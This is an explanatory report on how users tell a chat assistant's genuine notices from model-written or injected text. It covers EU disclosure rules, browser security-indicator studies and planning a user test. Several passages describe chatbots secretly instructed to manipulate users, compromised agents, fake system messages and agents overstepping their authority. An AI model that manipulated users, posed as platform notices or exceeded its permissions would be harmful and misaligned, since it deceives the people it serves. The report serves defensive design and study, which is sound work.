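A company must design its AI assistant so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually sufficient. Riskier settings, such as financial advice or AI companions, probably need reminders. A voice assistant should speak the notice, because a tone alone isn't enough. If a support chat mixes replies from a model and employees, the company has to identify the model's replies, except those an employee has properly reviewed and sent.

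The provider must also put machine-readable marks in generated text, images, audio and video, and give people a way to detect them. Summaries need a mark, but translations and exact reproductions of existing text do not. Organisations that use AI to make deepfakes, or to write text informing the public about matters of public interest, must disclose that they used it. This does not apply to text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. Article 50 also covers systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric data.

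These rules took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms.

Companies can follow the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* to show that they comply with the marking and disclosure rules. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft have signed the section for providers, according to the European Commission (2026). The code generally calls for both signed metadata and a hidden watermark. IPTC, a standards body for the news media, argues that only C2PA fits the code's description of signed metadata.

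Ordinary text can't carry metadata, so the code requires only a watermark, a statistical pattern in the choice of words that software can detect. According to *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a summary by the law firm Freshfields, the requirement applies only to text longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. Companies that signed the code must also make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027.

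Article 50 doesn't require a company to mark its genuine platform notices. The guidelines don't discuss such notices, but this follows from the limits they set. A fixed sentence such as "3 messages left today" isn't AI-generated, and the guidelines exclude simple automatic replies from the duty to disclose AI. They also exempt short interface labels from marking, even when a model writes them. The European Commission explains that the marking rule focuses on how content came about, "not on who created the content".

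The guidelines come closest to addressing who is speaking when they require AI agents to disclose the person they are acting for. That would help someone who receives an email from another person's agent, but it wouldn't help a Pell user judge an account warning.

The user also can't rely on a missing watermark to tell whether a notice is genuine. Under the code, a 30-word warning written by a model doesn't need a watermark, and a genuine 30-word notice from the company's software won't have one either.

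## What browser studies show about security indicators

Labels and reserved areas protect only users who look at them and understand them correctly. Researchers have tested this for more than twenty years with web browsers, which use signs such as a padlock to mark a secure connection or a genuine site. Most people overlook these signs and rarely notice when one is missing. They respond much better to a warning that stops them before they act.

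### Spotting fake websites

For *Why Phishing Works* (2006), Dhamija, Tygar and Hearst showed 22 university students and staff a series of websites and asked which were fake. Of the 19 scored sites, 7 were genuine, 9 were copies of real phishing sites, and 3 were fakes the researchers had built with more advanced tricks. On average, participants judged fewer than 12 of the 19 correctly.

The most successful fake copied the Bank of the West home page, at an address with two v's in place of the w, and fooled 20 of the 22 participants. The second most successful, a false PayPal page that displayed a fake address bar and fake security signs, fooled 18. Seventeen participants also rejected a genuine page from the broker Etrade, which had a plain design and an address on another company's domain.

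Five participants looked only at the page, including its logos, layout and wording, and never at the address bar. They got the five lowest scores. Some participants who knew about the browser's padlock put more trust in a picture of a padlock inside the page, which any scammer can add. Those who wrongly accepted the Bank of the West copy rated their confidence higher than the two who rejected it, at an average of 4.2 out of 5 compared with 3.0.

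The sample was too small to show whether age or education matters. The participants also knew that some of the sites were fake, so people who aren't expecting a trick would probably do worse.

### Imitation browser windows

In *An Evaluation of Extended Validation and Picture-in-Picture Phishing Attacks* (2007), Jackson, Simon and colleagues tested 27 people with a false browser window inside a real one. The false window imitated Internet Explorer and ran inside a web page, with a false address bar and a padlock that displayed false details when clicked. Participants first logged in to the real PayPal and Bank of the West sites, then judged whether 12 sites were genuine or fraudulent.

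The imitation window fooled 63% of participants. Because the study was small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 78%, but even 44% would make the trick worthwhile for a scammer.

The mismatched styling that alerted Lawrence to the fake didn't help these participants. Imitation windows in the wrong colour also fooled 63%, and most people found the mismatch hard to see even when the researchers pointed it out afterwards. Only three people rejected every imitation window. Two of them had tried to use a browser feature that the imitation lacked, and the third distrusted all pop-up windows. Testing the window worked better than looking at it, which supports giving users a check to perform, such as opening their account page from the menu.

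A newer version of the trick imitates the small pop-up window in which people log in to one site with their account from another. *Generating Phishing Attacks using ChatGPT* (2023) traces the name *browser-in-the-browser* to a security researcher known as mr.d0x, who described the trick in 2022. *Exemplifying Emerging Phishing* (2025) demonstrates a variant that victims reach through a QR code and whose false address bar was generated by a language model. Attackers may therefore need much less skill than in 2007. The 63% figure is almost two decades old, and today's users could be better or worse at spotting such windows.

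### Removing a genuine sign

In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (2007), Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues had 67 customers of one bank carry out small tasks on its website. Some used their own accounts, while others played an invented customer with a test account.

The researchers made the site look less safe at each of three logins. First they removed the padlock and the letters "https", which show that the connection is encrypted. Then they removed a picture that each customer had chosen and was told by the bank to check before typing their password. Finally, they replaced the password page with a full-page browser warning that recommended closing the site.

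| Change to the site | Own account: people who still entered the password | Playing a role: people who still entered the password |
|---|---|---|
| Padlock and "https" removed | 27 of 27 | 36 of 36 |
| Chosen picture removed | 23 of 25 | 35 of 35 |
| Full-page warning | 8 of 22 | 22 of 35 |

The totals fall because the researchers left out people whose actions they couldn't confirm. The changes always came in the same order, so some people may have heeded the warning partly because the earlier changes had made them suspicious.

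In the test with the missing picture, customers instead saw a false notice that the bank was upgrading the feature and that they should contact customer service if the picture didn't return within 24 hours. Almost everyone went ahead, even though the notice misspelled "maintenance". A company that puts a special mark on its genuine messages should therefore expect false notices to include an excuse for the missing mark.

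Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019), in *The Web's Identity Crisis*, studied a missing security indicator on a much larger scale. Some websites have an *extended validation certificate*, which a certificate company issues only after checking which legal entity runs the site. Chrome used to display that entity's name beside the address. For two weeks in January 2019, the researchers compared 1% of users of Chrome's standard version, who could not see the name, with another 1% who could. Each group included millions of browsers.

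People behaved almost identically whether or not they could see the name. Both groups submitted about 43 forms per 100 page visits and were equally willing to let Chrome fill in their card details. Visits to one of the 20 most popular sites with such certificates fell clearly, from about 19 per person to 14, but the researchers couldn't adjust this figure for how much each group browsed overall.

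People opened the information panel behind the name on 0.25% of page loads when the name was shown, compared with 0.02% when it was hidden. But they rarely did anything in the panel, so many of the clicks may have been accidental.

All the sites in this experiment were genuine, so it can't show how many people would have given a password to a fake. In a separate survey, the researchers showed 1,180 Americans a picture of a Google login page at an address belonging to TinyURL, a link-shortening service. When asked to identify the site, 85% answered Google. The researchers tried seven ways of displaying the address, most of them meant to draw attention to the real domain, and found no significant difference in how comfortable people felt about logging in. The researchers worked for Google, which makes Chrome, but their results agree with small studies by others from a decade earlier.

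### Why Chrome dropped the padlock

The padlock means only that outsiders can't read or alter what passes between the browser and the site. A scammer's site can have one too. *It builds trust with the customers*, by von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, reports a survey of 1,880 American Chrome users. Only 11% chose just the correct meaning, 59% chose it along with incorrect ones, and 30% didn't choose it. About half of all participants thought the padlock meant that it was safe to enter data on the site.

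The same survey is the best evidence that some people do notice a missing security indicator. Participants looked at a picture of an unfamiliar online shop and rated how trustworthy it seemed. When the picture showed a padlock, 74% would probably have continued with their order, compared with 50% when it didn't. About a quarter of those who saw no padlock mentioned its absence when they explained their rating.

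In the bank study, by contrast, nobody reacted to the missing padlock. The most likely reason for the difference is that the survey asked people to judge the shop's security, while the bank's customers were trying to look something up. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues suspect that people rarely judge security consciously in everyday browsing. The survey participants who noticed also drew the wrong conclusion, because the shop was legitimate and a padlock doesn't show that a site is honest.

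Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023) announced that Chrome would replace the padlock with a neutral settings icon that September. By then, more than 95% of pages loaded in Chrome on Windows used an encrypted connection, and so did nearly all phishing sites. An icon that appears on almost every site doesn't help people choose between sites, and an "AI-generated" label at the top of every answer has the same weakness. Chrome continued to mark unencrypted pages as insecure.

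### Warnings that interrupt

A browser can also block the page with a warning that the user must respond to before going on. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, describe an earlier experiment by Egelman and colleagues that compared this approach with a warning that didn't interrupt the user. Sixty people, who believed they were in a study about shopping, received phishing emails that looked like order confirmations. Among those who followed the links and saw a warning, the attack succeeded 90% of the time with the non-interrupting warning, 45% with Internet Explorer's interrupting warning and 0% with Firefox's.

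Jackson and colleagues similarly found that sites with lookalike addresses fooled participants 48% of the time without a warning and 11% of the time when the browser displayed a yellow "suspicious page" warning. Nobody accepted a site that the browser had blocked outright. The people who accepted a page with a warning hadn't noticed it.

Akhawe and Felt then measured what people did outside the laboratory. They used data from Chrome and Firefox users who had agreed to share it, covering 25.4 million warnings in May and June 2013. People continued past about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malware and phishing, and about a quarter of Chrome's. They continued past 33% of Firefox's certificate warnings, which appear when a site can't prove its identity, and 70% of Chrome's.

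Accuracy probably explains part of this pattern. The malware and phishing warnings relied on a Google list with very few mistakes, while certificate warnings often appeared because a legitimate site was badly configured. But accuracy can't easily explain why Chrome's users ignored certificate warnings much more often than Firefox's. Design may be part of the reason, because Chrome's warning took one click to dismiss and Firefox's took three. Thompson and colleagues note that later redesigns reduced the share of people who continued past certificate warnings.

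The case for specific warnings is plausible, but the evidence for it is less direct. In Chrome, the share of people who continued past a warning varied with the type of certificate error, which the warning described in its first paragraph. In Firefox, a fifth of those who continued also switched off a default option, so at least some of them were making a choice. But people can obey a warning without understanding it. Malkin and Egelman (2018), in *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings in the Field*, surveyed more than 6,000 people about real warnings they had just seen. They write that better designs have made more people obey warnings, but that earlier research suggests many still don't understand them.

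Warnings that interrupt users work better than passive signs, mainly because they require less of them. To notice that a sign is missing, people have to remember that it should be there and look for it while they are busy with something else and nothing seems wrong. A full-page warning stops the task and offers a way to leave the page, so users don't have to remember anything.

### When warnings become routine

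People pay less attention to something the more often they see it, which psychologists call *habituation*. Akhawe and Felt found evidence of this in their browser data. They recommend that designers limit how many warnings people see, according to CRN's *Google Chrome Users May Suffer From Attack Warning Fatigue*.

The evidence is a correlation, so it has at least two explanations. People may stop reading any warning that keeps appearing, or they may learn that a particular warning is usually a false alarm. Builders can show a more accurate warning fairly often if false alarms are the problem, but even a perfectly accurate warning will lose its effect if repetition alone makes people stop reading.

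How often users see warnings also depends on the browser's design. In 2013 Firefox remembered by default that a user had accepted a site's certificate, while Chrome repeated its warning on every visit. Someone who opened a badly configured office site every working day would have seen about 20 warnings in the first month with Chrome and one with Firefox. Remembering the choice saves the user's attention for new problems, but it also means a single mistake has lasting effects.

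Schechter and colleagues ran their study before the final release of Internet Explorer 7, when very few participants had seen its full-page warning. They cautioned that their result might fade if people saw the warning often and became complacent.

### Whether people take more care with their own accounts

Participants in laboratory studies have reasons to be careless. They may be using an invented person's password, the university seems safe, and the researchers have asked them to finish a task. If people are more careful at home, these studies could understate how useful security indicators are.

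For warnings, the objection is largely correct. In Schechter and colleagues' study, 63% of role players entered the password despite the full-page warning, compared with 36% of participants using their own accounts. Across all three changes, participants using their own accounts behaved significantly more securely than the role players as a whole, but the difference was not significant when the researchers excluded role players who had received extra security instructions.

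Field data also support the objection. In two laboratory studies that Akhawe and Felt review, between 55% and 80% of participants continued past Firefox certificate warnings on their banks' websites. In everyday use, users continued past a similar warning 33% of the time. In one of the laboratory studies, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them.

The objection is much weaker for missing indicators. All 27 people who used their own bank accounts entered their passwords when the padlock was missing, and 23 of 25 did so when their chosen picture was missing. Three people had refused to take part because of privacy concerns and may have been unusually careful. Even if all three would have stopped at the missing picture, 23 of 28 people would have gone ahead. Thompson and colleagues' experiment avoided the problem because it measured people using their own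 browsers for their own purposes.

Some laboratory studies make people look more careful than they are. Dhamija et al. and Jackson et al. both told participants to look for fakes, an instruction ordinary users don't get at home. Readers of such studies should check whether participants had something of their own to lose and whether they knew some sites were fake.

Making a phishing study more realistic can mean getting less consent from participants. Schechter and colleagues describe a study that sent students phishing emails without asking them first. When an email seemed to come from a friend, 72% of recipients responded, compared with 16% when it came from a stranger. Many recipients reported feeling angry and violated. As a compromise in their own study, Schechter and colleagues made the connection to the bank look insecure but kept it encrypted.

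### What applies to chat assistants

The findings about missing signs should also apply to chat assistants that reserve a bar for genuine notices. Just as browser users have to notice a missing padlock, chat users who see a false notice in an answer have to remember that a real one would have appeared in the bar, and most probably won't. The bar is still worth having because suspicious users can check it, but builders can't count on it to make people suspicious.

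Help pages can even do harm. Jackson and colleagues had one group read part of Internet Explorer's help file, which explained the browser's phishing warnings. This group was more likely than the control group to accept the imitation windows. The researchers attributed this to several participants expecting a warning on every fake page and taking its absence as a good sign. The groups were small, so the effect is uncertain. But Google's help pages for Gemini could mislead users in the same way, and Google could easily add a sentence explaining that the filters miss some attacks.

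Warnings that interrupt the user should work in a chat wherever the software can show them before the user acts, as OpenAI's link warning does. They can't stop someone from phoning a number in a false notice, because the call happens outside the application. Browser warnings' success rates also may not carry over to chat. A browser can check an address against a list of known phishing sites, but an assistant has no such list for deceptive sentences, so its warnings would be wrong more often and users would learn to ignore them.

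Unlike a web page, a chat message has no address bar of its own, so people may do worse in a chat than in the browser studies.

An AI assistant's company has an advantage over a browser maker because it controls how the whole conversation is displayed, so it can name the source of third-party text right beside that text. Browsers put their security indicators at the edge of the window, where many participants in Dhamija and colleagues' study never looked. Labels beside the text may work better than the padlock did, but only tests on AI interfaces can show how much better.

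Virtual reality is closer to chat in this respect, because a website can fill everything the user sees. *Look Before You Leap* (2020) describes a study in which participants saw real and fake versions of a sign meant to show that the browser was in control. One participant asked for a quick way to call up her real sign and compare the two side by side. An assistant's account page could allow a similar comparison if it listed the company's recent notices to the user.

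## Testing whether users can tell output from interface

No known published study measures how well people can tell a chat assistant's own notices from text its model wrote, though one may exist. For now, builders have to rely on research on related questions or test this themselves.

### Fake system messages on Alexa

The closest match is *Alexa, Who Am I Speaking To?* (Major, Huang and colleagues, 2019), which surveyed 237 people about Amazon's voice assistant. Alexa runs tens of thousands of apps from outside developers, usually in the same voice as Amazon's own functions. The researchers first explained that outside developers make some Alexa apps, then played five recorded messages and asked whether each was a real system message. Two were real, and the other three came from apps the researchers had built to imitate the system.

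One false message was that the device had lost its Wi-Fi connection and the user needed to hold down a button, which would actually have reset the device. Overall, 88.6% of participants thought the message was real, as did 92.7% of the 41 who had owned an Alexa for at least a year and used it several times a day, so experience doesn't seem to have helped. Some participants remembered hearing the message before, although the researchers had made it up.

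About 80% of people recognised the quiz game Jeopardy as an outside product, compared with 3% for an app that pretended to change parental controls. Jeopardy opens in the voice of the show's host, while the other app used Alexa's usual voice. Major and colleagues suggest that the change of voice helped people recognise the quiz, but Jeopardy is also a famous television programme, which may explain some of the difference.

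The participants were judging clips in an online survey, with nothing of their own at stake. The 88.6% figure is only the share of people who believed one false message. Someone who believes every message would also have believed that one, so measuring whether people can tell false messages from real ones also requires their answers about real messages.

### Alerts about manipulation during a chat

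Two experiments from 2026 tested alerts that appear while a chatbot is trying to manipulate the user. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 150 people used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. The researchers scripted 10 of the chatbot's 28 replies to include a manipulative tactic, such as flattery or a slanted comparison of two hotels. Participants could flag any reply they thought was manipulative.

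There were five groups of 30. One got no help. Two read a briefing about the tactics beforehand, and one of these also wrote an example. For the last two groups, a cartoon dog barked and displayed a warning whenever a classifier detected a tactic. One group could dismiss the warning, while the other had to type a reply before continuing.

Across all five groups, 80% of participants flagged none of the manipulative replies, and no form of help reliably changed this. But the dismissable warning did reduce how often people followed the manipulative suggestions, from 71.7% of the time among participants without help to 53.7%. Half of the participants without help picked a hotel that was more expensive and had worse ratings than the alternative, compared with 13% of those given the dismissable warning. The researchers had expected the compulsory reply to work best, but that group followed 63.0%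 of the suggestions, which was not significantly different from either 71.7% or 53.7%.

Counting only flags would have made the dismissable warning look ineffective. However, the warning may well have put people off good suggestions too, and the published rates can't show whether it did because they cover only the manipulative replies. In the group with dismissable warnings, the classifier raised about four alerts per person on replies with no scripted tactic and nearly nine on replies with one, so roughly a third of the alerts were false by that standard.

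*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) used no false alerts. In the experiment, 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot with secret instructions to push them towards a harmful view, for example about risky investments. About half used an ordinary chat window. The others used DISARM, an interface that warned them after the third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. It then tagged each reply that used a manipulative tactic and explained the tactic on request. On a 100-point scale, people's beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal without DISARM and 3.3 points with it.

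That is a large effect, but the chatbot chose its tactic before writing each reply, and DISARM displayed that choice. The 3.3 points are therefore best read as what near-perfect alerts could achieve. A real product would have to detect tactics from the text, and when the researchers had a language model try this, its agreement with human raters was close to chance. Every participant also had a manipulative chatbot, so the study can't show how people would react to warnings about an honest one.

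Both experiments measured resistance to persuasion, and neither tested whether people would believe a fake alert.

### Advertisements and other labels

Advertising in AI answers raises a similar question, because users have to notice that part of an answer serves someone else. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people who regularly read e-books choose an e-book to keep. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored and promoted those books in five ways.

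| How the researchers promoted the books | Participants who chose a sponsored book | Average score for spotting sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Near the top of ordinary search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in a chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| By a chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning beforehand | 55.5% | 35.1% |
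| By a chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The labels and warning roughly doubled the spotting score, but the fall from 61.2% to 55.5% could be chance. The score is the share of the books a participant named that were actually sponsored, and anyone who reported no bias got zero. Someone could read the word "Sponsored" and still not think the chatbot was biased, so the 35.1% doesn't mean that everyone else missed the label.

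When the chatbot persuaded without labels, only 22.3% of participants reported any bias, but those who did were usually right about which books it had promoted. As in the browser studies, participants mainly struggled to suspect anything in the first place.

Asking people directly whether they saw a label has its own problems. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), an earlier experiment with older models, about half of the participants whose chatbot displayed a "sponsored" icon said they hadn't noticed it. Some people also remember labels that weren't there. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults discussed a policy with a persuasive chatbot. Afterwards, 97.8% of those who saw a prominent "AI-generated" label remembered it, but 29.5% of those who saw no label also remembered one.

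The label made no meaningful difference to persuasion, probably because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. Opinions moved 12.6 points out of 100 without it and 13.1 with it. When the researchers also disclosed that the chatbot intended to persuade and how, opinions moved 6.3 points. This suggests that a label works better when it gives people new information, which favours wording such as "Not made by OpenAI" over "AI-generated".

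*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment that recruited 2,800 people to discuss a personal dispute with a chatbot that took their side. According to the title, warning banners changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them, so opinions and behaviour diverged in the opposite direction from AI Watchdog. A test of notices therefore has to record both what people think and what they do.

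### Permission requests

Agents that edit files or run commands often ask for permission first, and these requests are among the few platform messages that users have to answer. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about such requests and then surveyed 115. Practitioners understood an agent mainly through what they could see and review, such as its changes and logs. They were less sure how it handled data or what it decided out of their view. Their answers to a request depended on its risk and scope, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent, and where the agent was running.

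The study relies on people's reports of their own habits, so it can't show how often they approve something they shouldn't. Salerno and colleagues mention an experiment by Yan that comes closer to measuring this. In it, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work, and they explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped the agent's authority.

Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems show more clearly whether the user can undo an action. They also recommend against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may only reflect fatigue. An attacker can make a permission request misleading. If practitioners judge requests largely by whether they fit the task, they could approve a misleading one that seems plausible, so a team whose product asks for permission should include such requests in its tests.

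### A test that a product team can run

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful model for such tests. Its 303 participants worked with AI agents on everyday tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email, without being told that the agents were compromised or that this was a security test. Afterwards they were asked neutrally whether anything had seemed unusual. They noticed 8.6% of attacks with a single disclaimer at the start, 20.0% with a reminder beside every reply, and 25.0% with an alert that interrupted the work.

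The order matches the browser studies, but the sizes are uncertain. The paper gives about 100 people per group in one place and 183, 60 and 60 in another. It also describes no tasks with a healthy agent, so we don't know how many people would have reported something unusual anyway. A product team can measure this in its own tests by including genuine notices.

Suppose the company behind Pell, the invented assistant from the discussion of labels, wants to know whether a new origin label helps. It invites people to plan a holiday with Pell and tells them it will explain the study's full purpose at the end. Each person gets a test account holding a small cash bonus they can keep, because people take less care when they have nothing to lose.

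During the task, each participant sees one genuine notice and one false notice, in random order. The team writes two messages, one about an expiring session and one about a usage limit. The session message is genuine and the usage message false for half of the participants, and the reverse for the others, so the wording doesn't reveal which notice is genuine. Showing each person more false notices would produce more data but also make people suspicious.

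The test software should insert the false notice into the model's answer as fixed text, since a live model may not write what the team planned. In a sample of replies from Poonsiriwong and colleagues' chatbot, human raters found a manipulative tactic in only 88% of those that should have contained one. Any link in the false notice should lead to a harmless page that records the visit and discards whatever the visitor types.

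Each participant uses only one version of the interface. The team might compare the current design with one that has a label beside outsiders' text and another that has a bar reserved for genuine notices. It should first try the versions on about a dozen people. Smith and colleagues did this and removed a detailed side panel because people rarely used it. If customers use phones, the main test should include them, though Li and colleagues' study did not.

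The software records what participants do when each notice appears:

| Action | After a genuine notice | After a false notice |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the instruction | Correct | The deception has worked |
| Opens the account page to check | Safe, at the cost of a few seconds | Safe |
| Asks the model whether the notice is real | Unreliable | Unreliable |
| Carries on without responding | May miss something important | Safe, though perhaps only by luck |

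The team asks people for their opinions only after the task. It starts with a neutral question about whether they noticed anything unusual, then shows both notices again and asks whether each came from Pell's company. The second question prompts suspicion, so what people did during the task is better evidence of what they would do at home.

The debriefing should follow immediately. The team explains which notice was false, makes clear that the researchers planted it, and says why they hid the study's purpose. It also confirms that it kept nothing people typed and offers to delete their data. In the DISARM experiment, participants' trust in AI assistants generally fell in both groups, and Pell's company would not want people to blame the product for something its researchers did. Participants should also see where genuine notices appear, so that they can check notices themselves afterward.

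### Measuring sensitivity

The opinions yield two rates. The *hit rate* is the share of false notices that people call false, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of genuine notices that they also call false. A measure called *sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", combines them:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 50% gives 0, larger proportions give positive numbers, and smaller ones give negative numbers. If people call genuine notices false as often as they call false notices false, d′ is 0, which means they can't tell the two apart.

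Suppose participants label 70% of false notices as false, but also 40% of genuine ones. Then z(0.70) is 0.52 and z(0.40) is −0.25, so d′, the difference between them, is about 0.78. If half of the notices are false, participants will be right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Now suppose a new label raises the hit rate to 90% but also raises the false alarm rate to 70%. d′ is then 0.76, which means people have become more suspicious of everything but no better at telling false notices from real ones. So a team shouldn't judge a label by how many false notices it helps people catch.

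The team has to pool everyone's answers because d′ is unreliable for a person who has judged only two notices. d′ also has no finite value when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%. A common fix is to add 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total before calculating each rate.

### When false notices are rare

Half of the notices in the test are false, but in real use the share might be closer to one in 1,000. Out of a million notices, 1,000 would then be false and 999,000 genuine. At the rates in the first example, users would correctly identify 700 of the false notices but also mistake 399,600 genuine ones for false. Only about one in 570 of the notices they judged false would actually be false.

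People who rarely see false notices would probably call fewer notices false, whether or not they are, so the hit rate and the false alarm rate might both be lower outside the test. But at a 70% hit rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.07% or lower for at least half of the notices they call false to be false. That requires a d′ of about 3.7.

Vigilance is therefore a poor main defence. Users in this example would still believe 300 of the false notices and would distrust hundreds of thousands of genuine ones, including some about real break-ins or overdue payments. Urging them to be more careful could make things worse, since only about one in 780 of the notices that the more suspicious users in the second example called false would actually be false.

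The company therefore has to stop most false notices before users see them. If a user does become suspicious of a genuine notice, an account page that lists every genuine notice lets them confirm it in a few seconds.

Automatic warnings are also less reliable when manipulation is rare. In the AI Watchdog group with dismissable warnings, the classifier caught about 87% of the scripted tactics and raised an alert on about 23% of the other replies. These error rates were tolerable when more than a third of replies were manipulative. If only one reply in 1,000 were manipulative, about one alert in 260 would be correct at the same rates.

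### How many participants to recruit

Suppose 30% of people act on the false notice with Pell's current design, and the team wants to be able to detect a fall to 20%. For two groups of equal size, the approximate number of people needed in each is:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two proportions, 0.30 and 0.20. The 7.85 comes from two conventional choices, a 5% risk of finding a difference when none exists and an 80% chance of detecting a real one of this size. The formula gives 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.16) ÷ 0.01, or 291 people per design and 582 in total.

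Smaller improvements take far more people to detect. A fall from 30% to 25% would need about 1,250 per design. Comparing three designs with each other also takes more people per design, because each extra comparison adds a chance of a false positive. A standard correction for this raises the original 291 per design to 388.

With about 300 people per design, an estimated d′ of 0.78 would be accurate to within roughly 0.2. The team would have a good chance of detecting a difference between two designs only if it were at least about 0.4. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had only 30 people per group in AI Watchdog, so they interpret their flagging results as ruling out large effects but not small ones.

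The team also has to check that the new label doesn't make people ignore genuine notices. A small study can easily miss a real difference, so finding no significant difference isn't enough. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr decided in advance that an effect on persuasion of less than 3.7 points would be too small to matter, then tested whether the true effect was within that limit. Pell's team could accept a drop of up to 10 points in correct responses to genuine notices. If 60% of people respond correctly under both designs, showing that the drop is smaller than that takes about 377 people per design. That is more than the main comparison needs, so the team should recruit at least 754 people, plus extra to replace those whose data it can't use.
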